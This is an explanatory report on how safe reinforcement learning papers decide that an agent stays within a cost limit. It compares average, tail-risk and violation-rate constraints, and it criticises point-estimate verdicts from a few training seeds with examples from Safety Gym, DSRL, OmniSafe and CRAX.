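# Statistical standards for claiming that a reinforcement learning agent stays within a safety limit

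## What does it mean for an agent to stay within a safety limit?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a score for the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that score well. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some recorded harm, such as collisions or excessive speed, below a fixed limit. Whether a particular agent does so has to be tested. Its behaviour varies from one attempt to the next, and training the same agent again can produce quite different results, so any answer rests on a finite number of trials. Drug regulators face much the same difficulty and handle it with non-inferiority trials, which try to rule out an excess of harm larger than an amount fixed in advance.

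In some tasks from *Safety Gymnasium*, a public collection of test tasks, a simulated robot has to drive to a series of goals across a floor with hazard zones. The robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. An episode is one run of that policy from start to end. The robot earns reward for progress towards a goal. Each step inside a hazard zone adds one unit of cost, which the simulator records separately from reward. In this example, the limit is 25 units of cost per episode, the usual figure for these tasks. A training run is one complete training of the robot from scratch. A number called the seed fixes the random choices made during training, so a new seed gives a new policy even if the code is unchanged.

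### The usual claim concerns an average

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process, for which papers usually cite a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution of starting states, a reward and a cost for every step, a length for the episode, and a limit d. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's main formalism and released Safety Gym, a set of tasks built around it. Chance enters each episode through the starting state, the response of the environment and often the policy itself, so the total cost of an episode, C = Σ c_t, is a random quantity. The expected cost J_C(π) of a policy π is the average of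 C over infinitely many episodes, and the usual safety claim is

J_C(π) = E[Σ c_t] ≤ d.

The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy this inequality. Theoretical work often gives later costs less weight, but the limit normally applies to the plain sum of costs (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026, *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*).

This form is popular because expected costs add up step by step, so ordinary training methods work with little change. There is also an optimal policy that needs to know only the present state, not the cost so far. A common algorithm subtracts a multiple λ of the cost from the reward and raises λ whenever the average cost is above d. But *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that this correction depends only on the difference J_C(π) − d, so two policies with the same average cost receive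 the same correction, however differently their costs are spread over episodes.

The same paper gives an example with the limit of 25. A policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10. It satisfies the constraint even though one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. By Markov's inequality, which applies to non-negative quantities, a robot with an expected cost of 20 could reach a cost of 25 in as many as four episodes out of five.

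Optimisation does not avoid such mixtures either. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) studies a toy problem in which each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right stops both. If the expected damage may not exceed 5, an optimal policy moves left with probability 5/6 every time. The damage then averages 5, but a short calculation shows that it is zero in one episode out of six and above 5 in about one out of three. A policy that moves left five times and then right earns the same average reward and does exactly 5 units of damage in every episode.

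Whether it is enough to limit the average depends on the harm. For wear on a machine, the average is the right quantity because only the long-run total matters. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. An average limit is not enough here, because charge left over from other trips doesn't help a driver who is stranded on this one.

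### Three alternatives to the average

The most direct alternative bounds the violation rate, P(C > d) ≤ ε, where ε is the share of episodes that may exceed the limit, say 5%. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how to write this rate as an expectation. Score each episode 1 if its cost exceeds the limit and 0 if not, and the average score is the violation rate, so statistical tools for averages still apply. But this score ignores severity, since an episode with 26 units of cost counts the same as one with 2,600. A bound on the violation rate therefore sounds stricter than the usual bound on expected cost but does not imply it. A robot that gets stuck in a hazard zone for 1,000 steps in one episode out of twenty, and otherwise incurs no cost, has a violation rate of 5% and an expected cost of 50.

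Conditional value at risk (CVaR) brings severity back. At level ε it is the average cost of the worst share ε of episodes, and the usual formula for it is

CVaR_ε = min over η of { η + (1/ε) · E[max(C − η, 0)] }.

At the minimum, η is a cost that at most a share ε of episodes exceed, and the second term adds the excess beyond η, averaged over the worst share ε. For the policy with ten bad episodes in a hundred, CVaR is 100 at the 10% level and 50 at the 20% level. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that CVaR is never below the mean, which holds because the worst episodes cost on average at least as much as the rest. CVaR ≤ d therefore implies the usual claim that the mean cost is at most d. It also implies that at most a share ε of episodes exceed d, because if more did, the worst share ε would consist entirely of such episodes and its average would exceed d too. The drawback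 is that CVaR is estimated from few episodes. At the 5% level, a test of 100 episodes leaves only five to average.

The strictest requirement allows no violations at all. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes three versions, each of which must hold with certainty: the total cost stays within the limit, the agent never visits an unsafe state, or the cost of each step stays within a separate per-step limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the total-cost version as P(C ≤ d) = 1. Our robot could meet that version while spending 20 steps of every episode in a hazard zone, whereas a rule against violations at any step would forbid even one. Testing can disprove a claim that an agent never violates its limit, but it can't prove one, because the next episode could always contain a violation. A proof requires knowledge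 of the environment.

A softer version allows a small probability ε that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. A condition on an average is enough to guarantee this. For an episode of T+1 steps, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns 1 − ε/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −ε/(T+1) to each safe one, so the total is the number of unsafe steps minus ε. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most ε, and so is the probability of having any. However, an agent can stay within the allowed probability and still fail the condition on the average. For example, a robot that enters a hazard in one episode out of 1,000 and stays there for 200 steps has a 0.1% probability of entering an unsafe state, which is within a tolerance of 1%, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2, which exceeds the limit of 0.01.

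### How the claims come apart in trained agents

Moghimi and Ávila Pires provide real examples of this problem. They trained several variants of one algorithm, with five training runs per task, and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes against the cost limit of 25. CarGoal1 is a version of the hazard-zone robot, Ant is a four-legged walker that incurs cost when it moves too fast, and PointCircle2 is another navigation task. The variant UCP-NR penalises only the part of an episode's cost above the limit, while the others in the table penalise average cost.

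| Task and variant | Mean cost | Episodes above 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, UCP-Mean | 20.2 | 37.1% | 30.6 |
| CarGoal1, UCP-NA | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| PointCircle2, UCP-NR-Mean | 4.5 | 0.2% | 300.1 |
| PointCircle2, UCP-NR | 4.1 | 6.7% | 30.2 |

The measured mean cost is within the limit in every row. More than a third of Ant episodes still exceed the limit, though mostly by a little. A smaller share of CarGoal1 episodes exceed it, but the typical violating episode has a cost nearly twice the limit. The PointCircle2 rows give stronger reason to doubt that any one alternative measure is enough. UCP-NR-Mean has a far lower violation rate, but its violating episodes have an average cost of 300, twelve times the limit. That average is uncertain because it comes from only about ten of 5,000 episodes.

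The ranking of two methods can also depend on the measure. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that adapt to new tasks from experience without changing their network weights. It compares a baseline, Safe AD, with A-Lag, which adds a penalty on actions with a high predicted cost. On a simulated runner with a hidden speed limit, where the cost limit varied between 0 and 15, A-Lag had a lower mean cost (3.59 against 3.70) but exceeded the limit more often (in 15.8% of episodes against 12.3%). When A-Lag did exceed the limit, it did so by less, about 13 units against 20.

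The difference in mean cost is unreliable. It reversed in one of three training runs, and the interval Kwon and colleagues calculated for it includes zero. The comparison establishes only that two agents with practically the same mean cost can differ noticeably in how often they violate the limit.

### One policy or a training method

The claims so far don't specify whether they are about one trained policy or a training method. An engineer about to install one trained policy wants to know how that policy will behave, so the relevant sample is further episodes of it. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) includes a check of this kind, which runs a candidate policy on fresh episodes and accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on its violation probability is no higher than the allowed probability. The bound is calculated to lie above the true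 probability in a stated share of repeated studies. A policy that fails the check is labeled "unresolved", which does not mean "unsafe". A researcher who recommends a training method is making a claim about policies that do not exist yet. The sample for that claim consists of training runs, so a million episodes of one policy count as one observation.

The standard deviation measures how far single observations typically lie from their average. The standard error measures how much that average would typically vary across repeats of the study; for n independent observations, it is the standard deviation divided by √n. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. It extends about two standard errors to either side of the average with a large sample, and about 2.8 with five observations.

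Moghimi and Ávila Pires report the mean cost of 20.2 on Ant with two different intervals, ±0.3 and ±12.8. The narrow interval, from 19.9 to 20.5, apparently treats all 5,000 episodes as one sample. The wide one treats the averages of the five training runs as the sample and runs from 7.4 to 33.0, so the limit of 25 is well inside it. The narrow interval is appropriate for a claim about these five policies taken together, and the wide one for a claim about the method.

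The two intervals also imply a standard deviation of about 11 for single episodes and about 10 for run averages. If the five policies were alike, averages over 1,000 episodes each would vary by only about 0.3. Much of the 37% therefore probably comes from differences between policies, with some exceeding the limit often and others seldom, so a single Ant policy may be reliably good or reliably bad. For the CarGoal1 agent, the same calculation gives about 22 for episodes and 5 for run averages, which suggests that most of its variation is between episodes of the same policy, so whether a given policy stays within the limit may change from one episode to the next.

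A statistical test can be used to decide from such numbers whether to call a method safe. A one-sided test is the natural choice because only costs above the limit are harmful. The starting hypothesis is that the expected cost is at or above the limit. We reject it only if the measured average is so far below the limit that an unsafe method would rarely produce such a result, usually at most 5% of the time. A false positive here means declaring an unsafe method safe. Power is the probability of declaring a method safe when its true cost is below the limit by a stated amount. In the Ant example, the average is 4.8 units below the limit and the standard error over training runs is about 4.6. With five roughly normally distributed observations, a 5% test requires a gap of 2.1 standard errors, or nearly 10 units. The result therefore doesn't demonstrate that the method is safe, which may be due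 to low power as easily as to a true cost above the limit.

### The estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. A full statement of it specifies the form and object of the safety claim, along with several details that papers tend to leave implicit, including the stage of training and the test conditions. Most claims cover only the final policy, but Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require every policy that the agent uses while it learns to satisfy J_C(π) ≤ d. Moghimi and Ávila Pires warn that their results are not directly comparable with those of some earlier studies, which changed the simulator's time step or switched off its random layouts.

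A claim about a method also requires choosing how to summarise results over training runs. An average across runs can obscure a bad policy, just as an average across episodes can obscure a bad episode. If four policies have an expected cost of 10 and a fifth has 61, the average is 20.2, so the method is within the limit on average even though one policy in five far exceeds it.

For the robot, one possible estimand is the expected cost per episode of the policy saved at the end of one particular training run, over the task's random layouts and with the simulator's default settings. Another is the share of all possible training runs whose final policy exceeds 25 units in fewer than 5% of episodes under the same conditions. Five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each give a quite precise estimate of the first quantity but very little information about the second.

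## How do researchers now decide that an agent is safe?

In most papers, researchers train a method a few times, average the cost of the resulting policies over some test episodes, and call the method safe if this average is below the limit. They don't account for the uncertainty of the average when deciding. This point-estimate rule goes back to the protocol that Ray and colleagues published with Safety Gym in 2019, and papers from November 2026 still use it.

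### The Safety Gym protocol

Before Safety Gym, researchers had no agreed way to compare safe methods. Some plotted the cost during training and preferred the method whose curve had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit, while others counted visits to unsafe states. Ray and colleagues proposed three measurements for every training run: the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the average cost per step over all of training. They also proposed ranking any agent over the limit below every agent within it, however much reward it earns. Between two agents within the limit, one beats the other if it has a higher reward or a lower cost per step and is no worse on the other measure.

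The tasks have no built-in limit, because Ray and colleagues left that choice to the person designing the system. For their own experiments, they allowed unsafe interactions in 25 of the 1,000 steps in an episode, or 2.5%. They ran five algorithms on 18 tasks with three seeds each.

To compare algorithms across tasks, they converted the average cost J_C of each training run into a normalised violation,

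M = max(0, J_C − d) / (J_PPO − d),

where J_PPO is the cost that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, reached on the same task. A run within the limit scores 0, and a run as costly as PPO scores 1. They then averaged M over tasks and seeds and asked for a result of zero "(or within noise of zero)". They did not define noise.

A definition would have mattered, because runs below the limit cannot offset runs above it in this formula. The average is zero only if all 54 runs of an algorithm are within the limit, and no algorithm in the study achieved that. Over the 18 tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.018, PPO-Lagrangian 0.026 and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) 0.593. The gap between CPO and the other two is so wide that it hardly needs a test, but it is harder to decide whether 0.026 counts as zero. On a task where PPO exceeds the limit by 100 units, 0.026 corresponds to an average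 excess of 2.6 units. That excess could come from a small violation in every run, or from runs scattered normally around a true average exactly at the limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 6.5.

### Bold for safe, grey for unsafe

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains an agent on recorded behaviour, without letting it act in the environment during training. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the field's usual test collection, DSRL, which covers 38 datasets. The paper divides each cost by the limit, so in every task a value of 1 means the cost equals the limit. It then averages the result over three different limits, three seeds and 20 test episodes. An agent counts as safe if its average is below 1. The results table shows safe agents in bold, the rest in grey, and the safe agent with the highest reward in blue.

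Later papers adopted the convention with small changes. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses bold for safe agents, while *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses blue for all safe policies and grey for unsafe ones. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, March 2026) uses bold and grey for a new method, BCRL, and reports safe policies in all 38 tasks.

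Some of those bold entries have weak statistical support. In the task BallCircle, BCRL has a cost of 0.97 ± 0.27 in bold, and a competing method, CDT, has 1.07 ± 0.27 in grey. CDT earned more reward (0.77 against 0.69), but its grey entry excludes it from consideration. In PointButton1, BCRL is in bold with a cost of 0.79 ± 2.10. The caption does not define the figure after the ± sign. If it is the standard deviation over the nine combinations of seed and limit, a 95% upper confidence bound on the cost is about 2.1, or twice the limit. If it is the standard deviation over all 180 test episodes, the bound is about 1.05. In either case, the data do not rule out a cost above the limit.

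Averaging over three limits can also hide a violation. Costs of 1.5, 0.7 and 0.5 times their respective limits average 0.9, so a method can appear in bold type even though it exceeded one limit by 50%. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* defends the averaging as a way to describe performance under varying conditions, especially for methods that are sensitive to the choice of limit. That is a fair reason to average when summarizing performance, but the average doesn't show whether a method stays within any particular limit, so a reader with one limit in mind can't use it.

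The practice has changed little since. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (November 2026) uses three training runs of 20 episodes each and calls a policy safe if its average cost is at most the limit. It does use a single limit for each group of tasks, and it describes its results as "empirical safety under this protocol". Brahmanage and Kumar conclude from a similar amount of data that their method is "reliably ensuring safety". Researchers judge agents that learn by acting in the environment in the same way. Yu, Song and colleagues reported in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) that their method met the limit on mean cost in all six settings they tested from HASARD, a set of tasks in a first-person video game.

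### Extreme episodes in OmniSafe's plots

OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, reports more than average costs. Its *Case Study* plots the costs of individual episodes during training, over five seeds, and judges algorithms by their largest violations and by how often they stay within the limit. However, the plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which can remove the large violations that the comparison is meant to measure.

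Suppose that a policy has a cost of 100 in a share p of its episodes and no cost in the others. The bad episodes are √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, which is more than three whenever p is below 10%. In the earlier example of ten bad episodes in 100, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so the bad episodes fall exactly on the cutoff and stay in the plot. With nine bad episodes, the cutoff drops to about 95 and all nine are removed, so the policy appears to have no cost. They would also be removed if each had a cost of 10,000, because their distance from the mean in standard deviations depends only on p.

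Real costs often have a long upper tail. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, attribute this to cascades, in which a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble.

The library's results tables show the spread more clearly. At a limit of 25, OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports a cost of 21.72 ± 32.06 for PPO-Lagrangian on one car navigation task and 25.80 ± 34.99 on a similar task with a simpler robot. The point-estimate rule would pass the algorithm on the first task and fail it on the second, although the two costs differ by much less than either spread. Another algorithm in the tables ends each episode when the cost reaches the limit, and has a cost of 25.00 ± 0.00 on several tasks. It is safe under the Safety Gym rule, which allows a cost equal to the limit, but not under the DSRL rule,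 which requires a cost below the limit.

### Close verdicts in CRAX

In *CRAX*, a benchmark from June 2026, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues moved the simulation onto graphics processors. This made training fast enough for them to use ten seeds, a number they chose after studying how confidence intervals narrow with more runs. The benchmark has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. A method counts as safe on a task if its mean cost is below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward wins.

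Point Goal is similar to the hazard-zone task. On its easiest level, PPOLag, which is PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost, had a mean cost of 24.9. FOCOPS, which also restricts how far each update can change the policy, had a mean cost of 25.1. Only PPOLag was within the limit, so it won, although FOCOPS earned more reward (37.2 against 34.3). Their costs differed by 0.2, less than 1% of the limit.

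The paper's own data can be used to check how stable such verdicts are. Tomilin and colleagues also trained five methods on three tasks with three seeds, to see how much each method's settings matter. For each method, one of the configurations they tried was also used in the main results, so 15 combinations of method and task have one cost from three seeds and another from ten. Three of the methods have not been described yet: PPOPID adjusts the penalty with a more responsive controller, P3O raises it step by step while the cost is too high, and PPOSauté lets the policy observe how much of the limit remains.

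| Method | Point Goal (3 → 10 seeds) | Point Push (3 → 10 seeds) | Reacher Reach (3 → 10 seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 24.5 → 24.9 | **25.2 → 17.6** | 24.0 → 23.9 |
| PPOPID | **25.1 → 24.9** | **25.2 → 19.9** | 24.2 → 23.4 |
| PPOSauté | 93.6 → 94.0 | 48.4 → 244.3 | 12.1 → 6.2 |
| P3O | 25.2 → 25.2 | 25.3 → 26.7 | **25.4 → 24.6** |
| FOCOPS | 25.0 → 25.1 | **25.4 → 24.4** | 24.1 → 24.6 |

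The verdict differs in the five combinations in bold, a third of the total, where the method fails with three seeds and passes with ten. A sixth case is unclear because the 25.0 for FOCOPS on Point Goal may have been just under 25 before rounding.

The number of seeds is probably not the only cause of the five reversals. Both sets of runs lasted 500 million steps with the same listed settings, yet the cost of PPOSauté on Point Push is 48.4 with three seeds and 244.3 with ten. If the three runs were among the ten, the other seven would need an average cost of 328, far above the 228 of PPO, which doesn't try to avoid costs. On Reacher Reach, PPOLag's reward was 56.8 with three seeds and 100.2 with ten, and P3O's was 31.4 and 98.6. The paper also describes its cost figures both as averages over 128 evaluation episodes and as sums from the training episodes. The two sets may therefore differ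 in settings, code or measurement, so we can't use the five reversals to isolate the effect of adding seeds.

Another comparison within the paper holds the number of seeds constant. Tomilin and colleagues trained four of the methods (all but PPOSauté) with three seeds for 300 million steps, again including the main settings. From 300 to 500 million steps, the verdict changes in seven of 12 combinations if a printed 25.0 counts as unsafe. Five change from safe to unsafe and two from unsafe to safe. None of the seven costs changed by more than 1.6 units.

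### Why results crowd the limit

These reversals are common because so many results are close to the limit of 25. The five CRAX methods PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO have 60 mean costs across all three levels of Point Goal, Point Push, Point Circle and Reacher Reach, and 33 of these are within one unit of the limit.

The usual training method produces this result by design. After each batch of episodes, Lagrangian training updates λ, its penalty on cost, by the rule

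λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)),

where η is a small step size. With η = 0.01 and a limit of 25, an average cost of 35 raises λ by 0.1, and an average cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price for violating the constraint.

If a robot's average cost drops to 15, below the limit of 25, λ falls with every update and the penalty for entering hazard zones shrinks. Short cuts through those zones become worthwhile again, so the policy takes more of them and its cost rises. Above 25, λ rises and the policy takes fewer short cuts. Training can settle only where λ stops changing, which happens when the cost equals the limit, or when λ has reached zero and the cost is still below the limit. In the second case, the robot has nothing to gain from more risk. Training therefore settles at the limit whenever safety and reward conflict.

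In practice the cost often swings around this point, because the policy takes time to respond to a new λ. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and introduces a better controller to reduce the swings, but the target stays the same. CRPO also drives the cost towards the limit, even though it has no multiplier. It improves reward while its estimated cost is within the limit and reduces cost otherwise.

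The experiments in CRAX fit this explanation. When Tomilin and colleagues changed the limit to 15 or 35, PPOLag's cost moved with it. But the limit does not bind on the easiest levels of two walking tasks, where even PPO, which ignores the limit, stays below 25. PPO therefore counts as safe on both tasks and ranks first on one. A low cost can also mean that a method has learned very little. PPOLag counts as safe on every task at the hardest level, but on one of them its six-legged robot earned a reward of 0.0.

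Some researchers treat a result at the limit as the ideal. Li and colleagues measure how far a method's final cost is from the limit, in either direction, and count a smaller distance as better. They criticise one method as overly conservative partly because its cost on a navigation task was 8.2 when the limit was 20. Their reference method, PPO-Lagrangian, finished slightly above the limit on three of six tasks, with costs of 5.03, 20.70 and 36.17 against limits of 5, 20 and 35. They still say it satisfied its constraints, although it would fail the CRAX rule on all three tasks.

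This way of judging makes sense if the limit is a budget the agent is meant to use, since unused cost often means lost reward. But it prepares a method poorly for a safety test, because the test then has to distinguish costs slightly below the limit from costs slightly above it. To make that easier, a method would have to aim below the limit by some margin.

### How often the rule is wrong

The error rates follow from a short calculation. Suppose that the measured average is normally distributed around the true expected cost μ with standard error SE. The point-estimate rule then passes the agent with probability

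P(pass) = Φ((d − μ) / SE),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For a limit of 25, this gives:

| True expected cost | Pass rate, SE = 1 | Pass rate, SE = 2 | Pass rate, SE = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 26 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 7% | 23% |

An agent whose true cost is exactly at the limit of 25 passes half the time, however many training runs are averaged, because the measured average is equally likely to fall on either side of the limit. With a standard error of 2, an unsafe agent with a true cost of 26 passes 31% of the time, and a safe agent at 24 fails just as often. At that standard error, the chance of a false pass drops to 5% only when the true cost reaches 28.3.

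A standard error of 2 is realistic for these tasks. Li and colleagues report a cost of 36.17 ± 5.00 for PPO-Lagrangian on a pushing task with five seeds. If 5.00 is the standard deviation between runs, the standard error is 2.2.

Assuming a normal distribution also makes the rule look more reliable than it is when a method occasionally fails badly. For example, if nine training runs in ten produce a policy with an expected cost of 10 and the tenth produces one with a cost of 200, the method's expected cost is 29, which is unsafe on average. A study with three seeds has a 73% chance (0.9³) of missing the bad outcome. The chance is 59% with five seeds and 35% with ten. A study that misses it reports a cost of about 10, so the method passes comfortably and nothing in the data suggests a problem.

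Errors of this kind carry over into summary scores. At the middle level of CRAX, PPOLag is safe on 100% of tasks and PPOPID on 50%, but three of the four verdicts behind this difference could easily change in a repeat of the study. PPOPID failed four tasks with costs of 25.2, 25.3, 26.1 and 26.5, and its other four costs were all below 15. On the four tasks that PPOPID failed, PPOLag had costs of 24.4, 7.3, 24.9 and 24.2. Only the 7.3 is clearly different, and it came with about a third less reward.

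### The case for the rule

The best argument for the point-estimate rule is that it was meant to rank methods, not to certify agents. Ray and colleagues wrote that different situations call for different comparison rules, and they offered theirs to guide their own discussion. Nobody planned to deploy the simulated robots. A rough ordering is often enough for a researcher deciding which ideas deserve more work, and three seeds sufficed to show that CPO performed far worse than the Lagrangian methods.

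The rule also limits how much computation an evaluation needs. Even with three seeds, the full set of 18 tasks took so much computation that Ray and colleagues recommended a subset of six for groups with little computing power. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their evaluation, which took two weeks on one graphics processor, would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. A requirement of 50 runs per task would have excluded many academic groups from the field.

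A fixed rule also makes papers easier to compare. If everyone uses the same tasks, limit and number of episodes, authors have less freedom to choose a definition of safety that favours their method. This benefit is smaller than it seems, because protocols differ in their limits, in how they average and even in whether a cost equal to the limit counts as safe.

The argument from ranking justifies reporting averages from a few runs, but not labelling agents safe or unsafe, because those labels make the ranking less reliable. When every agent over the limit ranks below every agent within it, a difference of 0.2 units in cost can outweigh any difference in reward, as it did for FOCOPS on Point Goal. Authors could print the mean cost and reward with their uncertainty and leave out the colours. This would require no further training runs, and readers could see which methods are too close to the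 limit to separate.

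## How reliable are averages over a few training runs?

How often the point-estimate rule goes wrong depends on how much a method's results vary between training runs. Between 2017 and 2023, several groups measured this variation, mostly for rewards. They found that three to five runs are often too few to tell which of two methods is better, and that such small samples easily miss rare failures. The most direct evidence about safe methods comes from a study by Tomilin and colleagues with 20 seeds per task, published as part of CRAX in June 2026.

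### Same code, different averages

The best-known demonstration is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), by Henderson, Islam and colleagues. They trained TRPO, a standard algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups have the same true average.

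Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and Henderson and colleagues don't explain how they chose their split. Their p-value is also an average over all of training, not the result of one test. The experiment therefore shows that such a split can happen, but not how often it does.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference between two sets of runs of the same algorithm. They began by comparing what were presented as two algorithms on HalfCheetah, with five runs each. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, found a significant difference (p = 0.031), even though both groups used the same code, a standard implementation of the DDPG algorithm.

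Next, they took 42 runs of one version of DDPG, then repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, Welch's test wrongly found a difference slightly more often than the intended 5%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, did so about 10% of the time. A split as extreme as Henderson's should therefore be rare. A suitable test keeps false alarms close to the intended rate even with five runs, but comparing two averages by eye doesn't control that rate.

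Results vary with the implementation as well as the seed. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah, with five runs each, and got average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205. Differences in code could therefore explain some of the gaps between the three-seed and ten-seed results in CRAX.

Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't make a method's average more certain, because identical runs contain no more information about the method than one run does. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs of a hovering task in a robot simulator produced identical policies when they used the same seed. When five runs used different seeds, their final rewards had a standard deviation of 7% of the mean.

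### Real differences that go unnoticed

With few runs, a test is more likely to miss a real difference than to find a false one. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore differently. With five runs each, the average rewards were 3,523 and 4,905, and the difference was not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1). With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the p-value fell to 0.0037.

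Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six tests on simulated data and recommended Welch's test as the most robust. When the true averages of two methods differed by one standard deviation across runs, Welch's test detected the difference in 12% of studies with three runs per method, 27% with five, 55% with ten and 86% with 20. When the gap was half a standard deviation, the detection rate was 9% with five runs and only 69% with 50. A gap of one standard deviation is realistic, since two widely used algorithms, SAC and TD3, differed by 0.93 standard deviations over 192 runs of each on HalfCheetah.

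These problems also affected published rankings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent two to three hours of play to learn each of 26 video games. Researchers usually trained each method three or five times, averaged its score on each game and reported the median across the games. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published methods 100 times each, then drew smaller samples from these runs to see what other researchers might have reported.

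The medians varied so much that some published figures were far from the value expected over many repeats. For example, a method called OTR had a higher published median than one called DER, but the larger study suggested that DER's was higher. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For a method called SPR, the expected medians with five runs and with 100 runs differed by 0.03, over a third of SPR's average improvement over a competitor. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median needs 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly assumed were enough. They found similar problems on a set of simulated robot tasks, where most methods did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on.

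Since 50 to 100 runs are too expensive for most projects, Agarwal and colleagues proposed three tools for getting more out of three to ten:

- A stratified bootstrap interval shows the uncertainty of a summary score. It resamples the runs separately within each task, recalculates the score and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which tends to be too narrow with only three runs.
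- A performance profile shows the share of runs that score above τ, for every possible value of τ. For M tasks with N runs each, this share is (1/MN) Σ 1[x > τ], where x is the score of a run and 1[x > τ] is 1 if the score is above τ and 0 otherwise.
- The interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It varies much less from sample to sample than the median does.

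### Failures that small samples miss

Detection rates like those above assume that every run provides some information about the spread. This assumption fails when a method usually works but occasionally does very badly. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained DQN, another standard algorithm, on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld, and about 5% of runs did very badly. At that rate, a sample of ten runs has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of including no such failures, and a sample of five has a 77% chance.

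In an example from Patterson and colleagues, all ten runs had gone well, so the average was too high and the spread too small. Four of the intervals calculated from these runs did not contain the true average. A more cautious formula gave an interval that did, but its intervals were so wide that distinguishing DQN from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with only 30 for the ordinary bootstrap. The only solution they found was to do more training runs. On this task, about 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 gave an accurate average. In general, they advise that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few.

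They saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In a task with a cliff, some agents got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. The earlier example of a method with nine good runs and one disastrous one is therefore plausible.

Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals to readers who care about individual agents. A tolerance interval is a range that contains a stated share of all runs, with a stated confidence. If runs differ, it stays wide as more are added, whereas a confidence interval for the average narrows. The simplest one-sided version uses the highest observed cost as its upper bound. With ten runs, we can be 95% confident that at least 74% of all training runs would have a cost no higher than this maximum, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Even if all ten runs are within the limit, up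 to a quarter of future runs could still exceed it.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured ordinary variation with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This range ignores both ends of the distribution, so they measured bad outcomes separately with conditional value at risk, here the average of the worst outcomes. They applied both measures across training runs and across repeated trials of one trained policy, and used related measures for fluctuations within a run.

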